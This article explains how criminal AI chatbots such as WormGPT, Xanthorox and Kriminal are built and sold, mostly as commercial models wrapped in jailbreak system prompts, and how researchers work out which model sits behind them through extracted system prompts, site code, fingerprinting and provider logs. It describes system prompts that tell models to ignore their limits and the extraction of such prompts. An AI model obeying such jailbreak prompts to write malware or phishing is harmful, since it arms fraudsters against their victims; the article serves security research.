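# Criminal AI chatbots: custom models, repackaged commercial AI, or scams

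## What is being sold as a criminal chatbot?

A criminal chatbot is a chat service or language model advertised to people who want help with crime. Sellers have offered them since 2023 on hacking forums, in channels of the messaging app Telegram, on hidden sites that open only in the Tor browser, and on the ordinary web. Sellers promise answers to requests that ChatGPT and its competitors refuse, such as requests for malicious software (malware), phishing emails that trick people out of passwords or money, and instructions on fraud. The buyer gets a chat window but can't see which model is behind it, and sellers have commercial reasons to hide or misdescribe the model.

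### How a chatbot is put together

The replies come from a backend model, a large language model trained on huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. Users reach it through a front end, such as a web page, a Telegram bot or a small program on their own computer. The operator can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every message. When a user types a question, the model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question together, as Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks explained in The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. An airline might use a system prompt to give its help desk a name and a polite manner. The operator of a criminal chatbot uses one to give the model a menacing persona and tell it to ignore its limits,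 so the name on the screen doesn't show which model is behind it.

These parts can run on different computers with different owners. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, who analyzed Xanthorox for the security company Trend Micro, judged that its seller might run only the front end and leave the model on another company's computers (*The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*).

The developer of a closed model keeps the trained parameters, or weights, on its own computers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. Every request carries the customer's secret key, so the provider can see which account sent it and can cancel the key. Simonovich told The Record that xAI, the maker of the Grok models, could in theory spot criminal system prompts and revoke the keys behind them, though he expected a "cat-and-mouse game".

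An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download and run. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that developers cannot monitor what people ask these models, because they run on the users' own computers. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) similarly notes that no provider holds logs of the use of APEX AI, a self-hosted attack-planning tool, and that there is no account to ban. However, users who run models privately need their own hardware, and Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* names resource constraints as one reason why models without restrictions have been of limited use to criminals.

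Mainstream models refuse some requests because their developers train them to. After a model has learned from raw text, people rate sample answers, and further training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many providers also run separate filters on prompts and answers. Resecurity's *DIG AI* (2025) lists the motives as obeying the law, protecting users from harm, upholding ethical standards, and guarding the company's reputation and access to markets.

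A model that gives this kind of refusal may still have the knowledge to answer. Users can sometimes get past the refusal with a jailbreak, which is input written to make the model answer anyway. If the model is open-weight, they can also change its parameters, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. People call the modified model uncensored if it rarely refuses.

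### WormGPT, June to August 2023

On 28 June 2023, a user called Last advertised WormGPT on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum with a busy trade in hacking tools. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* records a second advertisement on 14 July on Exploit, a Russian-speaking forum. Last pitched WormGPT as a ChatGPT for "blackhat" users, people who hack for illegal ends, and said it ran on GPT-J, a free model from 2021.

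Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023) reprints the report that made the product known. Its author, Daniel Kelley, working with the security company SlashNext, had WormGPT draft an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. He called the result "remarkably persuasive", but it was a single email and he did not compare it with another model's output. More than 100 news websites still covered the story, according to Baron and Wojtyla's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (2024).

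Accounts of WormGPT's launch disagree. Ciancaglini and Sancho's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* dates it to March 2023, while Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates it to July. According to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, the developer, Last, began work in February, announced the project in March and released it in June, which accounts for most of the disagreement. SlashNext's report came out in July. SC Media's *Crimeware tool WormGPT* dates the start of development to 2021, probably by misreading SlashNext's sentence about GPT-J, a model that does date from that year.

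Prices also vary between sources, partly because more than one person was selling. Outpost24 found Last asking €100 a month, €550 a year or €5,000 for a private installation, while a second seller, Darkstux, asked $90 a month or $850 a year. Simonovich gives €60 to €100 a month. Krebs on Security (2023), the site of the investigative journalist Brian Krebs, reports licences from €500 to €5,000, which roughly matches Last's yearly and private installation prices but excludes the monthly one.

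How the two sellers were related is unclear. On 15 July, Last wrote that the project's developer was considering buying it outright. A Darkstux Telegram channel appeared the next day, and on 21 July Last warned customers that everything outside two forum threads came from "resellers or scammers". Outpost24 suspects that Darkstux was the developer. WormGPT was at least a working product. Also on 21 July, a customer published the address of the API it was using, which required no password, so anyone with the address could chat with the model for free.

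On 8 August Krebs identified Last as a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. The programmer told Krebs that he had about 200 paying customers and did 30 to 35 percent of the work himself. He said that WormGPT now blocked subjects including ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), drug trafficking and financial crime. He also said he wanted people to see the service as uncensored rather than criminal. In late July, though, Last was still telling forum members that WormGPT would write malware that antivirus programs could not detect.

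WormGPT closed on the day of the article, according to Simonovich, or the day after, according to Outpost24. Its developers blamed the publicity. Outpost24 notes that some customers had apparently bought yearly or lifetime licences, and that neither WormGPT nor the rival products launched that July lasted more than a month and a half. In a farewell message, Last called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could match it with a known jailbreak or by using GPT-J directly. He had told Krebs much the same before the exposure gave him good reason to belittle his product, when it was still on sale and the admission could only lose him customers.

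### A name anyone can use

SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) reports that after WormGPT closed, a forum seller offered Evil-GPT as its replacement on 9 August for ten dollars. FraudGPT had already appeared in July, and others followed through the autumn. Baron and Wojtyla describe buyers who asked some of these imitations for illegal help and got polite refusals like ChatGPT's. Forum members concluded that the sellers were offering ChatGPT under a new name.

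Other sellers reused the WormGPT name. Listings for a "WormGPT 3.0" appeared in 2024. On BreachForums, a forum known for trade in stolen data, a user called xzin0vich advertised another WormGPT in October 2024, and a user called keanu advertised yet another in February 2025. Simonovich obtained access to both and traced them to different backends. He says WormGPT has become a brand name for uncensored models, and Ciancaglini and Sancho consider it extremely unlikely that any of the newer services descends from the original. They also found a site similar to WormGPT whose operators were seeking investors and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 of them, though Ciancaglini and Sancho are suspicious of that figure.

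In 2026, SOCRadar bought access through a site using the WormGPT name. It paid in cryptocurrency, a human operator with poor English stepped in to supply the payment code, and a Telegram bot was answering questions within about an hour. Customers of such sites also risk having their data leaked. In February 2026, a BreachForums user posted a purported customer database from another WormGPT site, with the email addresses and payment records of more than 19,000 people.

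With so many unrelated products under one label, a finding about "WormGPT" means little until one knows whose WormGPT, and from which month.

### What was on sale in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots are one of several kinds of criminal AI product on sale. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Cynthia Kaiser of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon divides the market into four groups: language models for criminal use, faked voices and faces for identity fraud, AI built into malware and scam call centres, and jailbroken or stolen accounts with ordinary AI services. The accounts make up most of the offers and are the cheapest, with stolen ChatGPT logins starting at ten cents. Rapid7 (2026) sees the market dividing between cheap mass-market tools for inexperienced offenders and specialised platforms that help plan and run attacks.

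The table lists six of the chatbots by date. The price and nature columns contain only the sellers' own claims. The date for MessiahGPT comes from researchers at Accenture and Google Cloud, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive. For Kriminal, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* gives only the date of a website security certificate, 16 May 2026. Sites renew such certificates every few months, so the service may be older. The entry for Luciferus comes from *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026), which reports work by the security company Sophos.

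| Name | First advertised or seen | Advertised price | What the seller claims it is | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xanthorox | October 2024 (Telegram), February 2025 (forums) | $300 a month; $2,500 a year for the advanced package | Seller's claim: own models on own servers, no outside API | Sancho and colleagues |
| WormGPT 4 | 27 September 2025 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | Seller's claim: an AI "without boundaries"; silent on the model | Unit 42 |
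| DIG AI | 29 September 2025 | None reported; no account needed | Seller's claim: based on "ChatGPT Turbo" | Resecurity |
| Kriminal | 2026, launch date unclear | Free tier; paid tiers from $12.99 to $99 a month | Seller's claim: own model, "not a jailbreak" | ThreatDown |
| MessiahGPT | July 2026 | 50 free queries, then from $8 a month | Seller's claim: trained from scratch with no ethical constraints | Trellix |
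| Luciferus | 24 August 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum; $22 to $47.14 on its website | Seller's claim: own model with 120 billion parameters | Markovic |

Four of the six sellers claim to have their own model, which can help them make money even if the claim is false. Markovic notes that a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude stops working once the vendor patches it. A seller who convinces buyers that no such vendor is involved can therefore promise a product that lasts longer and offers more privacy.

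The supporting detail can be elaborate. MessiahGPT's operator describes a model divided into 128 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", of which 16 work on each piece of text, and shows a chart ranking it above ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Large. Trellix could not verify any of the architecture from outside. Luciferus has different tier names and prices on the forum and on its own website, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy. OpenAI has sold models with "Turbo" in their names, but not the "ChatGPT Turbo" in the DIG AI claim. Resecurity also found that some DIG AI jobs took three to five minutes, which it attributed to the operator's limited computing power. A rented OpenAI model would not normally be that slow, although a queue for access to it could cause the delay.

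Sellers also differ in how openly they market to criminals. MessiahGPT's advertisement lists ransomware and phishing kits among its uses. The developer of Xanthorox says the product is for security research and threatens to close the accounts of customers who build phishing sites. However, the system prompt that Sancho and colleagues extracted includes an instruction to ignore moral limits.

### Three hypotheses

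Three hypotheses could explain such an advertisement. Under the self-hosting hypothesis, the seller runs a copy of an open-weight model, either as released or after fine-tuning, on machines the seller controls. Under the wrapper hypothesis, the service passes users' messages to a model that another company runs, usually with a jailbreak in the system prompt, and resells the answers. Under the fraud hypothesis, the seller takes the money and delivers either nothing or a bot that refuses the requests it was sold to answer.

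A chatbot is self-hosted if the seller runs the model and a wrapper if another company runs it, whatever the model's licence. A seller who pays a hosting company for answers from Llama, Meta's open-weight model, is selling a wrapper, and the hosting company can cut the seller off. Fine-tuning doesn't prove self-hosting either, since some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on the provider's machines. Sancho and colleagues think this happened with Xanthorox.

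Several advertisements describe a model that criminals trained from scratch, which would be the purest case of self-hosting but is also the least likely. Sophos points to the expertise, data and computing power needed to train a new model, and Ciancaglini and Sancho found no genuinely homegrown model running on criminal infrastructure at the end of 2025. Imprecise descriptions have made such models seem more common than they are. Kaiser cited WormGPT as an example of a system built from scratch, and Baron and Wojtyla called it the only real language model developed specifically for cybercriminals, although its seller said it ran on GPT-J.

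More than one of these hypotheses can be true of the same service. A service can send different requests to different backends, as the code of Kriminal's website indicates, and an operator can change suppliers without telling anyone. A service can also be both a wrapper and a fraud, as were the ChatGPT imitations that refused their buyers' requests. Other sellers deliver nothing. Kaspersky's *Suspected phishing that mimicks WormGPT surfaces on the darknet* describes sites that promise a free trial of WormGPT but then demand payment up front.

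A wrapper sold as a custom model deceives the buyer even though it does what he wants. It writes his phishing email, but he believes his questions stay on a private server when they actually pass through a company that may keep records and can end the service at any time. When counting these products, it makes sense to reserve "fraud" for those that do not work and to record false claims about the model separately. Otherwise, nearly every wrapper with a boastful advertisement would count as a scam.

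### What a service runs on and what it can do

A wrapper can still be dangerous, because it is as capable as the model it runs on, which may be among the best available. Sancho and colleagues found no sign that Xanthorox's fine-tuning had added technical knowledge, so its strength depended entirely on the underlying model. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that none of the uncensored models free to download was as powerful as the Gemini model they believe Xanthorox used. The original WormGPT seems to have been more independent of the big providers, but it ran on a model with 6 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023.

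A chatbot that agrees to write malware may not produce malware that works. Sophos asked Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely and received source code, but Sophos did not run it, so the test confirms only that the service will answer such a request. The bot SOCRadar bought refused none of the requests SOCRadar describes, but its first keylogger (a program that records what a victim types) was a script easily found on the web, and its ransomware hardly worked. Neither test identifies the model behind the service, since a weak open-weight model or a cheap commercial one could have produced either result.

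## How can researchers tell which model is behind a service?

A researcher who buys access to a criminal chatbot can see no more of the model than any other customer can. Customers of legal AI resellers have the same problem. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on recognising models by their output, points out that nothing in an exchange with an API proves that the advertised model wrote the answer. It cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama gave answers statistically incompatible with the original model.

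Researchers rely on indirect evidence, all of which can mislead. The types of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are the seller's claims, the chatbot's own statement of what it is, a disclosed system prompt, technical traits such as how much text the model can handle, vendor names in the site's code, and the logs of the company that runs the model.

### What the seller and the chatbot claim

The seller usually knows which model the service uses, but often has reasons to lie. Rapid7 describes many underground offers as "short-lived, deceptive, or opportunistic rebrands". The Xanthorox developer claimed to run his own models, but Google later confirmed that the service had been using Google's. A dishonest seller with a wrapper would advertise a custom model just as an honest seller with a real one would, so the claim is weak evidence. An admission that costs the seller money deserves more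 weight, such as the remark by Last, WormGPT's seller, that buyers could use a free model instead.

Research on the market is a better starting point than any advertisement. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that by the end of 2025 the market had consolidated around services that resell jailbroken commercial models. A tester should therefore expect a wrapper around another company's model, but would still need to determine which company's.

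Sellers can also be wrong about their own product. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three popular resellers that offer cheap access to commercial models without disclosing where they get it. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses each advertised as providing a particular model), and 11 failed the identity check. At two of the resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A criminal who built a wrapper on one of these endpoints could believe it ran on GPT-5.

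The easiest test is to ask the chatbot what it is, but a model can't look up its own name and can give the right one only if its training or system prompt supplied it. Otherwise, models often guess from their training data, according to a reply on Google's developer forum in the thread *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*. The person replying asked Antigravity, the coding tool under discussion, the same question, and it answered "I'm Antigravity", which is the name of the product, not the model.

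Chatbots misidentify their underlying model often enough to matter. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined 27 models and found that seven identified themselves as a different model. Their outputs differed from those of the models they named, and the paper concluded that the claimed identities were made up. A chatbot that calls itself ChatGPT may therefore have no connection with OpenAI.

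Newer models still make this mistake. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested 102 models with 32 different prompts each and no system prompt, and found that 36 named a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, said it was ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a survey of 190 models, found that about 60 percent gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1 percent of its answers.

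Some models misidentify themselves far more often than others. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their identity indirectly, hiding the question in stories or pictures and following up as many as three times. MiniMax-M2.5 flatly claimed a wrong identity in 82 percent of conversations, while Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The exact percentages are uncertain because Krishna and Jain found that the AI model grading the answers did not consistently separate flat claims from hedged ones. The wrong answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If that pattern holds, a false "I am Grok" should be rarer than a false "I am ChatGPT", which makes a chatbot's claim to be Grok somewhat stronger evidence.

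Models are better at naming their family than their version. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never their exact name. In *Why are LLMs misidentifying themselves?*, a user of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI software, reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The data returned with the answer showed the true model.

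These error rates come from cases where nobody had a reason to disguise the model. The operator of a criminal chatbot can dictate how it identifies itself with one line in the system prompt. Most operators would want to hide the supplier's name, but some might claim to use a more impressive model than they do.

### System prompts and technical traits

A disclosed system prompt is more useful because it shows what the operator wrote. But testers usually get it by asking the chatbot, and a model can invent a prompt just as it can invent a name. One reasonable check is to ask repeatedly, because an invented prompt would probably vary. Sancho and colleagues retrieved the same prompt from Xanthorox on several attempts, and it also appeared without their asking for it while they were trying to change the chatbot's personality. An operator could still plant a decoy, though few would have a reason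 to plant one that contradicts their own advertising.

A prompt rarely names the model, but it can show that the operator needed a jailbreak. Sancho and colleagues found it odd that a supposedly self-hosted model would need one. A jailbreak is good evidence against the claim that criminals built the model to have no limits. It is weaker evidence against self-hosting, because ordinary open-weight models also refuse some requests, and a seller running an unmodified copy of Llama might add the same kind of prompt.

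Technical traits such as the context window and knowledge cutoff can narrow down which model a service uses. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Xanthorox reported a window of 72,000 tokens, from which Sancho and colleagues inferred that it ran on Gemini Pro 1.0. They cite no published window for that model, and the number was another self-report by the chatbot. Google's confirmation supports their conclusion that Xanthorox ran on a Gemini model, but not that the version was Pro 1.0.

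A tester can measure a model's context window by pasting in longer and longer texts and asking about a detail near the beginning. Glama's *Migrating to New Models*, a third-party copy of xAI's notes for developers, lists a window of 131,000 tokens for Grok 3 and 2 million for Grok 4. A service that recalled a detail from 300,000 tokens earlier would almost certainly not be running on Grok 3, unless separate software had searched the text for it. A failure would be much weaker evidence of which model is running, because the operator of a wrapper may cut off old messages to save money.

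Researchers can also estimate a model's knowledge cutoff more reliably by asking about dated events than by asking for the cutoff itself, unless the service can search the web. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a cutoff of April 2024 when it misidentified itself. Xanthorox had no information about reasonably recent software vulnerabilities, and its internet option returned only an error message, so web search did not distort that test. But many models have similar cutoffs, so a date alone seldom identifies one.

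Fingerprinting combines many small traits of a model's answers. The tester sends a fixed set of questions, measures how much the answers differ from those of known models, and takes the closest model as the likely match. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, LLMmap, on six endpoints they had built, three of which secretly ran a different model than advertised. It was right 96 percent of the time, wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest cases, and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. A second method, which tests only whether two sets of answers could come from the same model, missed almost 19 percent of the substitutions.

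Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove" which model is answering, and that an endpoint may change models after the test. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that methods limited to a model's outputs are less reliable than those that examine its parameters, because outputs vary by chance. Operators can also evade these checks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes providers that mix models at random or treat known test questions differently. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a provider that fine-tunes a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

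Most criminal sellers probably don't try to defeat fingerprinting, but they may do so by accident. Zhang and colleagues tested endpoints whose operators claimed to give the same answers as the official service. A criminal chatbot adds a persona and sometimes fine-tuning, both of which change how the model writes, so the 96 percent figure may not apply to it. The published studies of Kriminal, Xanthorox and DarkGPT report no fingerprint test of this kind.

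### Website code and provider logs

Anyone can read the code that a browser downloads to display a website. If the operator has left suppliers' names in that code, those names are better evidence than the advertisement, because the operator put them there for the site's own use rather than to persuade buyers.

This front-end code is limited evidence too, because the operator's own server normally sends the requests to the model, and visitors can't see what that server does. The code may list a supplier the operator has dropped or one the operator plans to add. The provider can also change which model handles requests for a given name. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for "grok-3" have gone to a newer model, grok-4.3, since that date, and developers did not need to change their code. An operator could also plant false names, although these would undermine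 a claim to have no suppliers.

The provider's logs are the best evidence, because they can link an account to the requests it sends, including the system prompt. They settled whether Xanthorox used Gemini. But a provider sees only its own share of the traffic, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that several commercial products powered Xanthorox. If the account is stolen, as Trellix points out, the log shows a genuine customer making the request, while the criminal is one or more steps away. Outsiders also have to take the provider's word for what the logs contain, and a provider that says nothing may have found nothing, may not have looked, or may prefer not to disclose what it found.

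Provider logs can confirm that a service is a wrapper around the provider's model, but a self-hosted model leaves no such logs. Confirmed cases will therefore lean towards wrappers even if self-hosting is common.

### ThreatDown's study of Kriminal

In August 2026 ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, published a study of Kriminal that used several of these methods. Kriminal's seller advertises a proprietary model, but ThreatDown found that the site's front-end code lists suppliers, each with a link to the page where the operators top up their credit.

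The list describes xAI as the "primary inference engine for all chat and agent runs", so xAI's models produce the answers. It also names Tavily as the supplier of web search and OpenRouter as the source of Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 for specialist tasks. OpenRouter is a model aggregator, a company that gives access to many providers' models through one account. xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

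ThreatDown then asked Kriminal's default version to drop its persona and name its model, and it replied that it was Grok 4, built by xAI. It also output its system prompt, a single block of text instructing the model to ignore its limits. ThreatDown calls self-reports "suggestive, not evidence" and warns that operators can make such a service report whatever they like.

A third answer is easier to trust. The chatbot named Tavily, which also appears in the code, as its search provider. Software usually sends a model a description of its tools with each request, so the model may have got the name from that description. If so, the answer suggests that at least one entry in the supplier list was in use.

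The code lists Grok 3 models (grok-3, grok-3-fast and grok-3-mini), but the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4, a mismatch ThreatDown does not discuss. xAI's redirect is a likely explanation, since a request for grok-3 would by then have reached grok-4.3. The retirement notice doesn't list grok-3-fast or grok-3-mini, though, so the redirect explains the mismatch only if Kriminal was using plain grok-3. The chatbot may also have given the wrong version, as models often do. Either way, the supplier would still be xAI. The mismatch is also slight evidence against a scripted answer, because an operator who wanted the chatbot to match the code would have made it answer Grok 3.

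The evidence for Claude is thinner. The code lists Claude, under the name CIPHER, as an option for long documents at 15 cents a message, but doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to it. ThreatDown reports no answer from CIPHER about which model it is. A note in the study's table of suppliers acknowledges that the code doesn't show the access route, but the closing summary states without qualification that Claude is handling the long-context analysis. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) is more careful and advises readers to treat Claude as a single finding based only on the code. The same caution should apply to Mistral Large and Llama, which also appear only in the code.

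### Combining the evidence

To illustrate how much each piece of evidence adds, using invented numbers, suppose that before the study a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Grok is Kriminal's main model. The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if Grok is the main model than if it isn't. Suppose the ratio is 30 for the code but only 3 for the chatbot's statement, because models misname themselves and operators can script their answers.

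The calculation uses odds. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the researcher multiplies the starting odds by both ratios:

0.25 × 3 × 30 = 22.5

Odds of 22.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 22.5 ÷ 23.5, or about 96 percent.

| Evidence counted (all numbers invented) | Odds for Grok | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
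| Chatbot's statement only | 0.75 | 43% |
| Code only | 7.5 | 88% |
| Both, if independent | 22.5 | 96% |

If the chatbot's statement adds no evidence beyond the code, the answer is 88 percent. This would happen if, for example, the operator had written the name Grok into both the code and the system prompt. SecureWorld treats the two findings as independent because ThreatDown obtained them separately, but separate tests can still detect the same claim by the operator.

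On these numbers, the code accounts for most of the increase in probability, so the result depends mainly on how far one trusts it. With a ratio of 10 instead of 30, the code alone would bring the probability to 71 percent. That might be a fair figure for Claude, if one again starts at 20 percent and uses the lower ratio because the code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access. Claude's involvement would then be likely, but not certain enough for the flat statement in ThreatDown's summary.

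Asking the same chatbot ten times would not justify multiplying by 3 ten times, because if a script produced the first answer, it would also produce the other nine.

### Who does the testing

Most of these studies come from companies that sell protection against the threats they describe. ThreatDown sells managed detection, a service that watches customers' systems for attacks. In its press release for a wider report, *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime*, ThreatDown warns that organisations have about six months to prepare and recommends round-the-clock monitoring of the kind it sells. Trellix recommends its own AI product. Sancho and colleagues mention that their employer, Trend Micro, sells a filter for AI providers.

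These interests give a company more reason to exaggerate the danger than to name the wrong model. But Sancho and colleagues called Xanthorox "somewhat underwhelming". Claims about size and popularity need more care. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the market, but the only usage figures it gives, more than 18,400 messages and more than 2,300 active users, come from Kriminal's own homepage. Even if both figures are true, they average about eight messages per user.

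Researchers can also test only what they can find and buy. Kriminal appears in Google's search results, and Xanthorox has a public GitHub page and a YouTube channel. Services that circulate only among trusted contacts are much less likely to appear in published studies. The seller's rules limit the tests too. Sancho and colleagues did not ask Xanthorox for phishing sites, which its developer forbids. They judged its Agentex tool, which is supposed to produce finished malware, from a demonstration video.

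Few companies publish enough for others to repeat their work. ThreatDown's Kriminal study is better than most because it quotes the supplier list and names the file that contains it, so readers could check the code until the site changed. It doesn't say how many times the researchers questioned the chatbot. The press release for ThreatDown's wider report explains in detail how the company counted uncensored models on the download site Hugging Face, but it lists the suppliers for WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox together, without saying which service used which supplier or how the researchers knew.

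Press coverage can make one study look like several. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) and SecureWorld's article both add comments from security executives, but neither reports a new test of the service. SiliconANGLE also notes that there has been no public statement about action against the accounts behind Kriminal, so the best evidence, the providers' logs, is still missing.

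Sometimes outside researchers can't tell. DarkGPT is a Telegram bot advertised to Russian speakers, with three free queries before the user has to pay. Trellix confirmed that the service was live and that its operators were promoting it, but wrote that whether it ran on a fine-tuned local model or a jailbroken public one was "unverifiable through external assessment". A Telegram bot has no website code to inspect, and if DarkGPT runs on its operator's own machines, no provider has logs of it either.

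## What have systematic counts of the market found?

To learn what most criminal chatbots run on, researchers have to collect many services by a fixed rule and identify the model behind each, because a close study of one chatbot can't show whether it is typical. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), short for "malicious LLM applications", was the first study to do this. It counted 212 such applications, all from 2023.

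### The Malla census

The 212 consist of 14 services for sale and 198 free chatbots on public websites. The researchers, then at Indiana University Bloomington, looked for paid services in nine underground marketplaces and forums. They used 145 search terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. GPT-4 did the first sort, and the researchers checked the remaining listings by hand. Only 25 advertised a criminal chatbot. Eleven vendors posted them, and one vendor posted 11 of the 25. The visible commercial market was small but grew quickly. The first listing appeared on 12 April 2023, and the number rose from two to 12 during July and August.

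The free chatbots came from FlowGPT and Quora's Poe, two platforms where anyone can make a bot by choosing a model and writing a system prompt. Lin and colleagues searched the platforms with 73 keywords and found 749 bots, 571 of which a classifier flagged as "not safe for work" based on their text. The researchers asked the flagged bots for malware, phishing emails and scam websites, making each request three times. They counted a bot if it gave at least one usable answer, meaning code that compiled, a readable email or a page that worked in a browser. The final count was 125 bots on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

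This procedure could miss criminal bots or count ordinary ones. A classifier of that kind may miss a bot whose description is criminal but not obscene. The procedure also required only one usable answer, which an ordinary bot on the same model might occasionally have given. Lin and colleagues report no test of ordinary bots for comparison.

### Which models the 2023 chatbots used

The model behind a free bot was easy to identify because the bot's page on Poe or FlowGPT named it. This listing is better evidence than a seller's claim because the platform supplied the model.

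Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 paid services, two as free samples and seven by buying them. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code that showed which OpenAI models they used. The Poe page for XXXGPT's demonstration bot listed GPT-3.5, and BadGPT's network traffic indicated the same model. Lin and colleagues list CodeGPT and MakerGPT as jailbreak prompts and give no backend for either.

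For the other three, DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, the researchers built a fingerprinting tool. They gave each of six candidate models 20 requests for malicious code, and repeated every request six times at each of 21 temperature settings, which control how random a model's wording is. Six queries failed, leaving 15,114 answers. The researchers converted the text and code of each answer into numbers and trained a neural network to tell which candidate had written it. In tests on answers held back from training, precision and recall were both 0.87, which means roughly that the tool was right 87 percent of the time when it named a model and recognised 87 percent of the answers each model had written.

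The tool attributed DarkGPT to OpenAI's Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an open-weight model. It could choose only among the six candidate models, so it would have mislabelled a service running on any other model. However, each result matched a separate clue. DarkGPT's chat page named Davinci-003, EscapeGPT's traffic contained the name "gpt-3.5-turbo", and FreedomGPT's public code led to the Luna model. Random guesses among the six models would match all three clues about once in 216 attempts.

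In total, Lin and colleagues identified eight backend models behind seven paid services and all 198 free bots.

| Backend model | Developer | Paid services | Free bots | Weights open to download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 3 | 174 | No |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0 | 6 | No |
| Davinci-003 | OpenAI | 2 | 0 | No |
| Davinci-002 | OpenAI | 1 | 0 | No |
| Claude-instant | Anthropic | 0 | 14 | No |
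| Claude-2-100k | Anthropic | 0 | 2 | No |
| Pygmalion-13B | PygmalionAI | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Tap | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Four of the seven identified services ran on models that Lin and colleagues call uncensored, meaning they can produce any content without filtering. This category includes Pygmalion-13B, Luna and both Davinci models. The count is weaker evidence of self-hosting than it may seem, because OpenAI never released the weights of the Davinci models. Sellers reached them through OpenAI's API, and WolfGPT and Evil-GPT did so without a jailbreak, since these older models seldom refused requests.

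Six of the seven paid services and 196 of the 198 free bots, or 202 of 205 in total, used commercial models with closed weights. Two of the other three were free bots for which FlowGPT supplied Pygmalion-13B, so they were wrappers too. The third, FreedomGPT, is the only one of the 205 that may have been self-hosted.

### What the Malla figures measure

Nearly all of the 205 come from two platforms where builders could choose only from the models the platform offered, so the census does not show that 99 percent of all criminal chatbots ran on commercial models in 2023. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was popular on these platforms because it had no limit on queries and more jailbreaks existed for it than for other models. The census probably also misses services shared in private groups and models run on people's own computers.

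The seven paid services are a better guide to what buyers got, but they are a small sample. The researchers could not obtain five other services, including the two best known, FraudGPT and WormGPT. If WormGPT ran on GPT-J, as its seller said, counting it would lower the share of paid services that used commercial models from six of seven to six of eight.

The number of bots is also a poor guide to the number of users. FlowGPT shows how many times people have used each bot, and the criminal bots averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary bots. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign of alarming demand, but a few very popular bots could account for the high average, and one person can use a bot many times without committing a crime.

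Prices for the paid services ranged from $5 to $199 a month. Some sellers charged by the message instead; DarkGPT's charged $0.78 for 50 messages. Products that consisted only of jailbreak prompts tended to be cheapest, and the researchers found no clear link between price and quality. They also note that a conventional worm, a type of malware that spreads by itself, was on sale for $399, about twice the price of the most expensive chatbot. The comparison is loose because the worm is finished malware, while a chatbot is a tool that may not be able to write any.

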